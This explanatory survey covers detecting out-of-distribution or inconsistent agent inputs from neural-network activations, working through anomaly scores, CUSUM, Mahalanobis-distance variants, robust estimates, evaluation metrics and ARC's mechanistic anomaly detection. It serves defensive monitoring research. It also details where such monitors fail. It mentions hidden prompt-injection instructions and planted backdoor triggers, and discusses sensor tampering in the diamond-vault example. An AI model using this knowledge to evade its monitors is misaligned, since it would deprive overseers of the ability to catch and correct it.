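# Detecting shifted or inconsistent agent inputs from a model's activations

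## What the detectors measure and what can change in an agent's input

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action until its task ends. In most current agents, a neural network makes the choice. Developers train the network on some range of situations, and outside that range its behaviour is hard to predict. It may cope, or it may continue smoothly with a plan that no longer works. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to notice when a network has left that range, so that somebody can stop the agent or hand control to something safer. A detector can examine the network's inputs, its outputs, or its activations, which are the numbers the network computes in between.

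### Activations

A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, does fixed arithmetic on them and passes on a new list. The list at a given layer for a given input is the network's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. Training, not a person, determines what each number tracks.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a small network that looks at an image of a maze and steers towards a piece of cheese. About halfway through the network, its activation consists of 128 grids of 16 by 16, or 32,768 numbers per image. In 11 of these grids, the high values are at the cheese's position. Setting a single number in one of those 11 grids to a large value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze instead, so the activation holds usable information about the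 situation. The activation depends only on the layout of the maze and the positions of the cheese and the agent. If the maze and the cheese's position are unchanged, two visits to the same square produce the same 32,768 numbers, however the agent got there.

A language model has an activation at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) of its text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main model in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), has 28 layers, each with 3,584 numbers per token. Detectors commonly use one layer and the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole prompt but not yet written anything. When the model works as an agent, the prompt is a transcript. In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), the transcript for an agent that operates a computer's command line starts with the instruction and a first observation, followed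 by repeated rounds of reasoning, an action and its result. The transcript grows with each turn, so the activation at turn 61 can depend on what happened at turn 3, but experiments are needed to determine whether a detector can use that dependence.

### From activations to an alarm

The detectors share a recipe, and a monitor for customer-service agents shows all of it. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, record the activation $h_t$ at each step $t$, at the last prompt token before the agent acts. Their reference set, the body of data that counts as normal, consists of runs that ended in success. From it they compute the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each of the $d$ numbers in the activation. A new step then gets the anomaly score

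$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert_2 .$$

To score an activation, the detector computes how many standard deviations each number lies from its mean, squares these distances, averages them and takes the square root. If an activation had only two numbers, lying 3 and 4 standard deviations from their means, its score would be $\sqrt{(9+16)/2}$, about 3.5. Ordinary activations score about 1. A run's score is the highest score among its steps, and the threshold is set so that 10% of the trusted runs would exceed it.

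The score measures how much an input differs from the reference set, not whether it involves failure or danger. The detector can therefore flag an odd but legitimate customer request and will miss a disaster that resembles ordinary business.

Every step of the recipe allows other choices. For policies that play Atari games, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, read the layer just before the output, fit a separate description of normal for each action the policy can take, and judge every game state by itself without combining scores at all. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, object to that last choice because it throws away the history of scores. They add the scores up instead, with a method from industrial quality control called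 the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In the version that Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, uses, the running total is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa),$$

where $\kappa$ is an allowance subtracted at every step. With $\kappa = 1$ and a score of 1.5 at each step, the total rises by a half each time and passes a threshold of 4 at the ninth step, though no single score came anywhere near 4. A maximum suits one glaring step. A cumulative sum suits a small shift that persists.

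### What can change

Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) usually divide the changes into two kinds. Nasvytis and colleagues call an anomaly "sensory" if it alters what the agent observes but not how the environment works, and "semantic" if it alters $P(S' \mid S, A)$, the probability of the next state $S'$ given the present state $S$ and the action $A$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates the first kind with an agent trained by day that has to drive a car at night, and the second with a car whose tyres have lost some of their grip.

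For a detector that reads activations, it also matters whether any single observation looks strange on its own, as the night-time street does. OOD detection originally focused on unfamiliar observations like this one.

Other inputs are inconsistent. Each piece is familiar, but the pieces contradict each other or what the model learned in training. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) includes two examples in its tests on a simulated moon lander. One shuffles a sensor's readings in time, so every value is a real reading from that sensor, but height and speed no longer match. The other replaces each observation with the one from up to ten steps earlier. A language agent can receive similarly inconsistent input when a file listing contradicts the one it read five turns earlier.

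The last kind of change is a rule change, where the same action starts to have different effects. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) simulated wind by cancelling a share of the agent's commands in one direction and strengthening its commands in the other, starting partway through a run.

These kinds of change can overlap. A lander with a stuck engine will soon tumble into positions it never encountered in training, so its observations become unfamiliar too. For a model that remembers its last action, a rule change is also an inconsistency. A rule change is hard to detect when it never produces an unfamiliar observation, and a toy example isolates this case.

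An agent moves along a corridor of ten cells. It observes which cell it is in and which cell holds a lamp. Its two controls, "left" and "right", move it by one cell. Whenever it reaches the lamp, the lamp jumps to another cell. During training, the agent has met every combination of positions many times. In a run of 100 steps, the two controls swap at step 60, when the agent is in cell 5 and the lamp is in cell 8. The agent chooses "right" and lands in cell 4, then chooses "right" again and lands in cell 3. Both positions are familiar from training. Only the pairing of the command with the result is new, and one such pairing is already strong evidence of a change for any model that tracks both.

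The counterpart for a language agent is a "delete" tool that starts moving files to an archive partway through a long job. Its description and confirmation message stay the same, so the agent reads nothing new until, perhaps, a search returns a file that should be gone or the disk stays full. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which developers rename parameters and reword descriptions but the tool's behavior stays the same. A detector of unfamiliar text would presumably react to the harmless rewording and miss the switch to archiving.

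Agents recognize problems more often when they come with an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), six models treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, and in 58.8% when it returned a well-formed wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% probably overstates how well they detect wrong values. Singh and colleagues also find that agents often encounter evidence that their environment has changed and fail to act on it, which is one reason to want a separate detector.

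### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives five normal steps the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and gives four steps after a change the scores 2.5, 6, 7 and 9.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. The four anomalous scores and five normal scores form 20 pairs. The 2.5 is higher than two of the normal scores, the 6 and the 7 are each higher than four, and the 9 is higher than all five. The anomalous score is therefore higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. Some detectors score below 0.5, which means they tend to rank anomalies as more normal than normal data.

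AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a detector needs one to raise alarms. With the threshold at 5, the detection rate (the share of anomalous cases that raise an alarm) is three out of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate (the share of normal cases that raise one) is one out of five, or 20%. To compare detectors at the same strictness, researchers often lower the threshold until it catches 95% of the anomalies and report the false-positive rate there. In this example that means catching all four anomalies, so the threshold has to drop below 2.5. Catching the one remaining anomaly triples the false-positive rate to 60%, because the normal scores 3, 4 and 8 now all raise alarms. A detector that can't distinguish anomalous cases from normal ones would have a false-positive rate of about 95%.

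Two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can differ a lot on this measure. On a lander whose every movement had become larger by a constant factor, a learned model of the lander's motion gave Mittag and colleagues an AUROC of 0.927 and a false-positive rate of 17% at 95% detection. On a lander with a stuck engine control, their best detector had an AUROC of 0.919 and a false-positive rate of 51%. (These detectors read the lander's states and actions, not a network's activations, but the measures are the same.)

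A false-positive rate can be a share of time steps or of whole runs. Danesh and Fern report that their detectors raise an alarm on roughly 10% of normal time steps, which they consider far too many for practical use. In the corridor, that rate would produce about six false alarms before the controls swap. Naagarajan and Streif also allow a rate of 10%, but theirs is a share of whole runs.

Detection delay is the number of steps between the change and the first alarm after it. For runs in which no alarm ever comes, Mittag and colleagues count the whole remaining length of the run as the delay. Suppose the controls swap at step 60 in three corridor runs, with 40 steps remaining. If the first alarm comes at step 63 in one run, at step 67 in another and never in the third, the delays are 3, 7 and 40. Their mean is 16.7, which is not close to any of the three. The motion model with the AUROC of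 0.927 had an average delay of 297 steps out of a possible 334. It usually ranked changed steps above unchanged ones, but its threshold was the highest score seen on held-out normal data, and scores after the change seldom reached it.

A detector's scores can drift upwards during a run even when nothing has changed. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the last two thirds of untouched runs as anomalous, one of their detectors still reached an AUROC of 0.812. A matched-time comparison corrects for this drift by comparing, for example, the score at step 75 of the swapped run with the score at step 75 of a twin run whose controls never swapped. Under that comparison, the same detector's average AUROC over nine kinds of anomaly fell from 0.901 to 0.539, which is hardly better than chance. Language agents seem especially prone to this drift because their prompts get longer at every step, whether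 or not anything else has changed.

### Reading outputs instead

Activations are worth reading only if outputs, which are much easier to get, don't give the same warning. The simplest output signal is confidence, the probability that the model gave to its answer. A related signal is perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came. A model that gave each word that came a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A monitor can also use behaviour alone. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) counts things like repeated actions, loops and execution errors, which works even for a commercial model whose internals are inaccessible.

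Access to activations probably does not always give a better detector, although Dubey, whose own monitor reads only observable behaviour, concedes that it does. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tests ways to detect when language models state falsehoods. Output confidence was more effective than a classifier trained on activations in six of seven models above 410 million parameters. *AP-OOD* (2026) compares scores for detecting five kinds of text from outside a small language model's training data. Perplexity reached an average AUROC of 0.776, while a standard distance on the activations reached 0.678. On posts from the forum 4chan, the distance scored 0.353, well below the chance level of 0.5. Activations did better on the customer-service agents, where the activation score of Naagarajan and Streif reached 0.787, compared with 0.551 for a comparison of the transcripts' text and 0.433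 for a second language model acting as judge.

One advantage of activations is that a detector can read them before the model writes anything, and so before the agent acts. They also do not depend on how the model explains its reasoning. A model's stated reasoning is its most readable output, but *Recursive Governance* (2026) cites earlier findings that features of the input can shape an answer without appearing in the explanation.

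Activation scores can beat perplexity, even though the standard distance did not. A language model computes its word probabilities from its last layer's activations, so whatever perplexity picks up must have been present in the activations across the text. The standard distance lost that information when it summarised the activations. *AP-OOD* uses a score that learns how to weight a text's tokens when pooling them, and this score reached 0.867 on the same five kinds of text, higher than perplexity.

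## Measuring distance from normal activations

The anomaly score for the customer-service agents treats each number in an activation separately, but in a trained network the numbers are usually correlated. If two numbers nearly always rise and fall together, a high value of one with a low value of the other is unusual, even if each value is common on its own. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for these correlations. Many activation detectors use it, simplify it or try to fix its flaws.

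### Deriving the score

Let $x$ be an activation with $p$ numbers and $\mu$ the mean of the reference set. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is a $p$ by $p$ table. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average of $(x_i-\mu_i)(x_j-\mu_j)$ over the reference set. The diagonal therefore holds the variances, and an entry off the diagonal is positive if the two numbers tend to rise together. A Gaussian, the bell curve in $p$ dimensions, with this mean and covariance has the log density

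$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma - \tfrac{p}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

Only the first term depends on $x$. Without the factor of minus one half, it is the score:

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

A larger score means a less probable activation. (Strictly this is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, but most detectors use the squared form.)

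The formula is easier to understand along different axes. Every covariance matrix has $p$ perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the data are uncorrelated. If $\lambda_d$ is the variance along direction $d$ and $l_d$ is how far $x$ lies from the mean in that direction, then

$$D^2(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{p} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}.$$

So the score is the distance along each direction in standard deviations, squared and summed over all directions. A small step in a direction where normal data hardly vary can raise the score more than a large step in a direction where they vary a lot.

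Take two numbers with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Then

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The point $(1,-1)$ scores $(1+1+1.8)/0.19 = 20$, while $(2,2)$ scores $(4+4-7.2)/0.19$, about 4.2. The scores differ because the variance is only 0.1 along the diagonal through $(1,-1)$, where one number rises as the other falls, compared with 1.9 along the diagonal through $(2,2)$, where both rise together.

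If the activations are Gaussian, the score of a normal case is a sum of $p$ independent squared standard normal variables, so it follows the chi-square distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom. For $p=2$, 95% of normal cases score below 5.99. The point $(1,-1)$ scores far above this cutoff and $(2,2)$ scores below it, even though each coordinate of $(1,-1)$ is one standard deviation from the mean and each coordinate of $(2,2)$ is two. A score that ignored the correlation would be 2 for $(1,-1)$ and 8 for $(2,2)$, so the same cutoff would flag $(2,2)$ instead of $(1,-1)$.

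The corridor with the swapped controls has this structure. We can write the agent's last command as $+1$ for "right" and $-1$ for "left", and its last movement the same way. The two numbers normally agree, but after the swap a "right" command produces the pair $(1,-1)$. A distance score could therefore detect a rule change from familiar observations, provided the activation contains both the command and its result. The maze network's activation contains neither, because it depends only on the current picture.

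Covariance must also be able to express the relation. Suppose the corridor has a lever that reverses the controls, so that the movement equals the command times the lever's position, again written as $+1$ or $-1$. If all permitted combinations are equally frequent, every pair of these three numbers has zero correlation. The covariance matrix is then the identity, so every combination of $+1$ and $-1$ scores exactly 3, whether or not the rule permits it.

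### One Gaussian per class

A single Gaussian fits clustered data poorly. Suppose normal activations form two equally large clusters around $-5$ and $+5$, each with variance 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 26, so a point at 0 gets the lowest possible score, even though almost no normal activations lie near it.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit one Gaussian to each class that an image classifier can recognise. Every class $c$ has its own mean $\mu_c$, all classes share one covariance matrix, and the score is the distance to the nearest mean:

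$$M(x)=\min_c\,(x-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_c).$$

With this score the point at 0 gets 25.

Lee and colleagues infer from the softmax function that a trained classifier's activations "might" be Gaussian. The softmax turns the classifier's last activation $x$ into class probabilities, which makes the log ratio of any two class probabilities a linear function of $x$. Gaussians with a shared covariance also give linear log ratios, because their quadratic terms cancel. But linear log ratios don't imply Gaussians, since multiplying every class's density by the same function of $x$ keeps the log ratios linear. The softmax is therefore compatible with many non-Gaussian shapes. OOD detection depends on this common factor, because it determines how probable an activation is under any class at all.

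The score still worked well in Lee and colleagues' experiments. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and showed it pictures of house numbers. With the threshold set to reject 5% of normal photographs, the classifier's confidence detected 32.5% of the house numbers and the distance score detected 54.5%. Two additions raised the distance score's detection rate to 96.4%. The first changes each image's pixels slightly in the direction that lowers its distance score, which helps separate normal from abnormal images but requires a backward pass through the network for every input. The second takes a weighted sum of the distances from several layers, with the weights fitted on validation samples. Zhang and colleagues object that an agent's developer has no labelled anomalies to fit such weights on, although Lee and colleagues report that tuning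 on normal data alone works about as well.

Sharing one covariance matrix reduces the data needed, because every class contributes to the same estimate, but it assumes that all classes scatter in the same way. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that this assumption often fails in image classifiers, as does the Gaussian assumption itself. In one network with 87.1% accuracy on ordinary images, the length of the activation vector varied far more, both within and between classes, than expected under the Gaussian assumption. With the threshold set to reject 5% of normal images, the distance missed 58.2% of the images from unfamiliar classes in this network, compared with 31.3% in a slightly less accurate network whose activations fitted the assumptions much better.

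Variation in length makes detection worse because short activations receive low scores whether or not the image is normal. Plain black or single-colour images produce little activity in the network, so they often pass as normal. Müller and Hein divide every activation by its length before fitting the Gaussians. This consistently improved detection across 44 networks, and the share of missed images fell to 18.4% on the best one. The division requires almost no extra computation, but it makes anomalies that change only the length of an activation undetectable.

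A detector can also give each class its own covariance matrix, but it then needs enough reference data for each class, which is hard to get for an action that an agent seldom takes. The distances also stop being comparable across classes. In the log density, the term $\log\det\Sigma$ is constant only if all classes share the same $\Sigma$, and a score that leaves it out favours classes with wide scatter. A point 15 units from the mean scores 225 for a class with a standard deviation of 1 but only 2.25 for a class with a standard deviation of 10, so one widely scattered class can make almost any input look normal.

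### Relative distance

A distance that sums over all directions can miss an anomaly when most of them carry no information about it. Suppose an activation has 1,000 uncorrelated numbers and an anomaly shifts one of them by 5 standard deviations. A detector that used only that number would be almost perfect. But the squared distance over all 1,000 numbers averages 1,000 for normal inputs, with a standard deviation of about 45, and the anomaly adds only 25 to it, so the AUROC falls to about 0.65.

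*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern in a real network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested on the similar photographs of CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 photographs differed from normal ones in the 120 directions with the greatest variance. They looked like normal ones in all the other directions, which contributed a large part of the total distance. The AUROC was 0.750.

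Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background score:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(x) = D_c^2(x) - D_0^2(x),$$

where $D_0^2$ is the distance under one Gaussian fitted to all the data without regard to class. In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are nearly identical, so their contributions cancel. The AUROC rose to 0.811.

How much the relative distance helps depends on the network. Ren and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, to try to detect user requests of a kind not in the reference set. Before BERT was trained on the task, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.755 and the relative distance 0.920. After training, they reached 0.979 and 0.976. Ren and colleagues suspect that this training removes most of the uninformative variation. That did not happen with DNA sequences, where the plain distance got worse as the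 network got better. Between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531.

Subtracting the background cancels deviations in any direction that does not separate the classes, so the relative distance there is close to zero however far the input deviates. If the classes are an agent's actions, the method therefore misses a changed rule that affects activations only in directions unrelated to the choice of action. The method also needs at least two classes. With a single class, the two Gaussians are the same and every input scores zero, so a language agent that writes free text would need some other division of its data or another background.

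### Fewer numbers to estimate

*Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the relative distance works less well in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate. The plain distance has the same problem. An activation at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 3,584 numbers, so the covariance matrix has about 6.4 million distinct entries. If the reference set has fewer inputs than the activation has numbers, some directions show no variance, and the matrix has no inverse.

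The remedy that needs the least computation is to keep only the variances, as the score for the customer-service agents does. Another is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance and discards the others. Shrinkage keeps every direction but mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix, which raises the smallest variances and makes the matrix invertible. The Ledoit–Wolf method, a standard form of shrinkage, chooses the proportions from the data.

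A detector can also score inputs without a covariance matrix. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) records, for each neuron (a single number in the activations), the range between a low and a high quantile of its values on normal data. A new input's score is the number of neurons outside their ranges. This method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and takes very little time. The table applies these simplifications to the two points from the worked example.

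| Version of the score | Score of (1, −1) | Score of (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 20 | 4.2 |
| Variances only | 2 | 8 |
| Shrinkage, 20% identity matrix | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| PCA, one direction kept | 0 | 4.2 |
| Neurons outside their central 98% range | 0 | 0 |

All four simplifications weaken the signal of the abnormal combination, and three lose it. PCA does worst on this example because the whole anomaly lies in the direction it discards. How often that happens in practice depends on the kind of anomaly. Ren and colleagues' photographs stood out in the directions of greatest variance. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, report the opposite for language models under attack, with the clearest signs in numbers that hardly vary on normal prompts. An inconsistent input breaks a relation that normally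 holds, so I expect it to show up in a direction with little normal variation too.

 

Ranges still did well in the tests of Hinkamp and colleagues. Over 12 tabular datasets, their average AUROC was at least 0.79, against 0.76 for the best of 18 other methods, none of which was a Mahalanobis distance on activations. On a large image classifier, ranges separated ordinary photographs from a mixture of astronomical images and optical illusions with an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.68 for the best alternative. A wide network may make up for some of the correlations that ranges miss. If one of its neurons computes the difference between the two numbers in the worked example, that neuron's central 98% range is about $-1.04$ to $1.04$, and the point $(1,-1)$ falls outside it with a value of 2. This might also explain why ranges did better than almost all the other methods even on untrained networks,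 since a layer with random weights computes hundreds of such combinations.

It is also hard to set a threshold for the number of neurons outside their normal ranges. If each range covers 98% of a neuron's normal values, a normal input puts an average of 40 out of 2,000 neurons outside their ranges. Hinkamp and colleagues raise an alarm at 200. If the neurons varied independently, almost no normal input would reach 200, but correlated neurons leave their ranges together, so the false-positive rate has to be measured on normal data. They tested only classifiers that judge one input at a time, not agents.

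### Robust estimates and the Atari experiments

The reference set itself may contain anomalies. Suppose it has 99 readings with mean 0 and variance 1, and one faulty reading of 50. The estimated variance rises to about 26, and the score of a new reading of 6 drops from 36 to 1.2. A robust estimate limits this damage. The minimum covariance determinant method searches for the subset of a given size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which is the most compact part of the data. It then computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone. The search takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. The resulting estimate also describes only the core of the normal data, so rare but normal activations can get very high scores.

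Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of estimate on agents that play six Atari games. They used PCA to reduce the 512 activations in each policy's last layer before the output to 50 dimensions, then estimated a separate mean and covariance matrix for each action, either in the ordinary way or robustly. The detector flags a new frame if its distance to the nearest action's Gaussian exceeds 67.5, the 95% cutoff of the chi-square distribution with 50 degrees of freedom.

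Half of the test frames were abnormal. Some had random noise, some had adversarial changes (small changes computed to make the policy choose its worst action), and some came from another game. A detector that never raises an alarm is therefore right 50% of the time.

| Game the policy plays | Abnormal frames | Accuracy, plain distance | Accuracy, robust distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | from Asterix | 50.4% | 90.6% |
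| Space Invaders | from Asterix | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Asterix | from Space Invaders | 49.4% | 46.4% |
| Tutankham | from Enduro | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Enduro | adversarial changes | 99.4% | 95.9% |

The plain distance failed to flag nearly all Asterix frames as abnormal for the Breakout policy, even though they look nothing like Breakout to a person. The policy's last layer holds what the policy needs to choose a move in Breakout, and a picture without a ball or a paddle may produce an unremarkable activation there. The robust distance corrected this in most cases. For the Asterix policy, it raised the accuracy on Breakout frames from 50.1% to 95.0%, but its accuracy on Space Invaders frames was 46.4%, which is worse than chance. Because the test used equal numbers of normal and abnormal frames, this means that the detector flagged normal frames more often than abnormal ones, by 7.2 percentage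 points. Using separate covariance matrices instead of a shared one made little difference to the plain distance, whose accuracy changed by less than five percentage points in 32 of 36 tests.

The robust distance also failed when the reference set was slightly contaminated, a case it should handle. In the appendix, its accuracy on Breakout with Asterix frames is 87.9% with a clean reference set but 48.3% when Asterix frames make up 1% of the set. This may be because the method groups the data by action. If the policy responds to most of the Asterix frames with the same rarely used action, they can make up the majority of that action's data, and the robust method then treats them as the core of the normal data.

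This evidence dates from 2021 and covers small networks that play simple games. Individual figures may also be unreliable, because the main table and the appendix sometimes give different values for the same setting. For Fishing Derby with frames from Tutankham, the robust distance has an accuracy of 62.0% in one and 88.5% in the other. Every anomaly in these tests was a strange image, so they provide no evidence about detecting changed rules.

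### Does the chi-square cutoff hold?

The cutoff of 67.5 is attractive because it comes from a formula, which lets a developer set a false-positive rate of 5% without collecting more data if scores follow the chi-square distribution. Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that scores do follow it, but the proof has a gap. They show that the distance to one given Gaussian follows a chi-square distribution, then assert "without loss of generality" that the smallest distance over all actions does too.

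The smallest distance cannot exceed the distance to the Gaussian that the activation came from, and it is often less. Take two classes in one dimension with means 0 and 1 and variance 1. The 95% cutoff is 3.84, the square of 1.96, so an activation raises an alarm only if it lies more than 1.96 from both means, which puts it below $-1.96$ or above 2.96. Only 2.7% of normal activations fall there. The mistake therefore makes the detector less sensitive and cannot cause extra false alarms. If the rest of the argument holds, the false-positive rate is at most the nominal 5%.

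The results for Enduro nevertheless suggest extra false alarms. The robust distance has the same accuracy, 95.9%, in five of the six Enduro tests, which use random noise, two strengths of adversarial change and frames from two other games. The detector is unlikely to miss such different anomalies at the same rate, so it probably caught all of them and made errors only by raising false alarms on the same normal frames. In that case, because half the frames are normal, a false-positive rate $f$ gives an accuracy of $1-f/2$, so $f = 2(1-0.959) = 8.2\%$. This is about one false alarm in every 12 normal frames, compared with a nominal rate of one in 20.

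The appendix gives accuracies for three nominal rates. For one strength of adversarial change on Enduro, the same calculation gives the following rates, again assuming that the detector missed nothing.

| Nominal false-positive rate | Robust: accuracy | Robust: implied rate | Plain: accuracy | Plain: implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.5% | 7.0% | 99.5% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 7.8% | 99.4% | 1.2% |
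| 10% | 95.8% | 8.4% | 99.3% | 1.4% |

If the detector missed some anomalies, the true rates are lower than these. The robust rate at a nominal 10% is therefore at most 8.4%, so the nominal rate is wrong there either way. If the detector missed none, the nominal rate of 1% is seven times too low, and about 7% of normal frames score above all three cutoffs. Raising the nominal rate from 1% to 10% then adds only the 1.4% of normal frames that fall between the lowest and highest cutoffs, where the chi-square distribution would put 9%.

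Taking the minimum over actions can only lower scores, so it cannot explain these frames. More likely, the activations have heavier tails than a Gaussian, like those Müller and Hein found in image classifiers, and the robust estimate fits the core so tightly that points in the tails lie far outside it. The plain estimate includes the tails in its covariance, which would explain both why it raised few false alarms and why it missed some foreign frames. For either version, a developer has to measure the false-positive rate on normal data not used to fit the detector.

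### Displacement and scatter

A more recent detector applies the distance to how an activation changes between layers. Min and colleagues take the last token of the prompt and subtract the activation at each layer from the activation at the next. They score each difference using the variances alone, which avoids a covariance matrix with thousands of rows. This gives one score per layer, or 28 to 48 scores depending on the model. They standardise these scores and compute a full Mahalanobis distance on them, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The reference set needs only 200 normal prompts.

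The detector caught every instruction that an attacker had hidden as text in an email or a programming question, on all four models. For one email, adding the hidden instruction raised the score on Llama-3-8B from 3.5 to 19.0, past the threshold of 5.2. The false alarm rate in these tests was 13% to 19%, above the 10% target. The reference prompts have to come from the same kind of work as the inputs being checked, since general instructions did not work as a reference for emails or code.

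Min and colleagues then tested whether the same score could predict a model's wrong answers. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, the AUROC was 0.567, 0.580 and 0.475 for the three models tested, which is close to chance. On Llama-3-8B, the layer scores of wrongly answered questions were more spread out, by about 13% on average. They conclude that their distance detects displacement, where activations move away from the normal centre, but misses dispersion, where activations scatter more widely around the same centre.

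The evidence for wider scatter is clear on only one model. The difference was borderline on Qwen2.5-7B ($p=0.062$) and absent on Gemma-2-9B ($p=0.757$). Min and colleagues report that the variance on Llama-3-8B was 1.73 times as large for wrongly answered questions, but this figure exaggerates the difference because it averages only the 8 of 32 layers where the difference was statistically significant. They mention another possible reason for the failure, which is that the detector reads the model's state before the model starts to answer, while the error may arise only as the model writes.

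Scatter is harder to detect than a shift in the mean because most of the wider distribution still overlaps the normal one. In one dimension, if anomalies had the same variance as normal cases but a mean 3 standard deviations away, the squared distance would separate them with an AUROC of 0.97. If they had the same mean but 1.73 times the variance, the AUROC would be 0.59. Scatter is easier to detect when it affects many directions at once. With 32 independent layer scores that all had 1.73 times the normal variance, the AUROC would be about 0.94. The distance therefore misses scatter that is slight or confined to a few directions.

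A changed rule could well produce such slight scatter. After the swap in the corridor, the agent still visits familiar cells, and its activations may not all move in the same direction. A single activation has no scatter, so a detector would have to collect activations over several steps and compare their covariance with that of the reference set. Each step adds to the detection delay.

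## Mechanistic anomaly detection: flagging unusual internal processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag inputs on which a model reaches its output by an unusual internal process, even if the output looks normal. A distance score is less specific, because it measures how far an activation lies from normal ones, whatever the reason. Paul Christiano developed the idea of mechanistic anomaly detection with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and described it in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows about the world when its outputs can't be trusted.

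### The diamond in the vault

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. In every case in the reference set, the predicted pictures show a diamond because the diamond stays where it is. In a new case, a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames. A good enough model predicts the theft, so it predicts the same pictures as before. The output is normal, but the usual explanation for it, that the diamond stays in place, no longer applies.

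Let $f(x)$ be a number that summarises the model's output on input $x$, such as whether the predicted pictures show a diamond. On the reference set, $f$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the task is to work out how much of the deviation $f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that produce this ordinary variation and how much from something new.

Whether a model processes $x^*$ unusually is a separate question from whether $x^*$ is unfamiliar. A model that has learned to add may use its usual method on two numbers that weren't in its training data. An OOD detector might reasonably flag that input, but a mechanistic detector should not. Conversely, a prompt of everyday words may contain one that triggers a behaviour somebody planted during training, so that the input looks ordinary but the processing is unusual.

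The method also doesn't require a full account of the processing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) outlines a monitor that translates activations into named features, traces how they combine into each word, and passes the result to a second model for inspection. A mechanistic anomaly detector only has to flag unusual processing, which someone else can then investigate.

ARC concedes that it has no adequate definition of a "reason", but describes how a detector could work if it had one. Suppose the diamond appears safe in the reference set for three reasons: nobody tried to steal it (90% of cases), a guard stopped a thief (9.5%), or a camera froze (0.5%). The developer does not know which reasons are bad, but is confident that they account for at most 1% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of cases might then be the complete set of good ones. The first two reasons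 cover 99.5%, so the frozen camera might be bad, and the detector flags every new case that depends on it. Every set that reaches 99% includes the guard, so guard cases pass. If guards had stopped thieves in only 0.5% of cases, and nobody had tried to steal the diamond in 99%, the detector would flag guard cases as well.

ARC considers a related false alarm more severe. If the reference set contains no attempted thefts, a clever defence is a new reason for the diamond to be safe, and the detector may flag it just as it would flag tampering. A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. The camera and the plate agree after a successful defence because the diamond is still in place, but after tampering they agree only because the thief arranged it. ARC has mostly set this remedy aside until it has a workable definition of an explanation.

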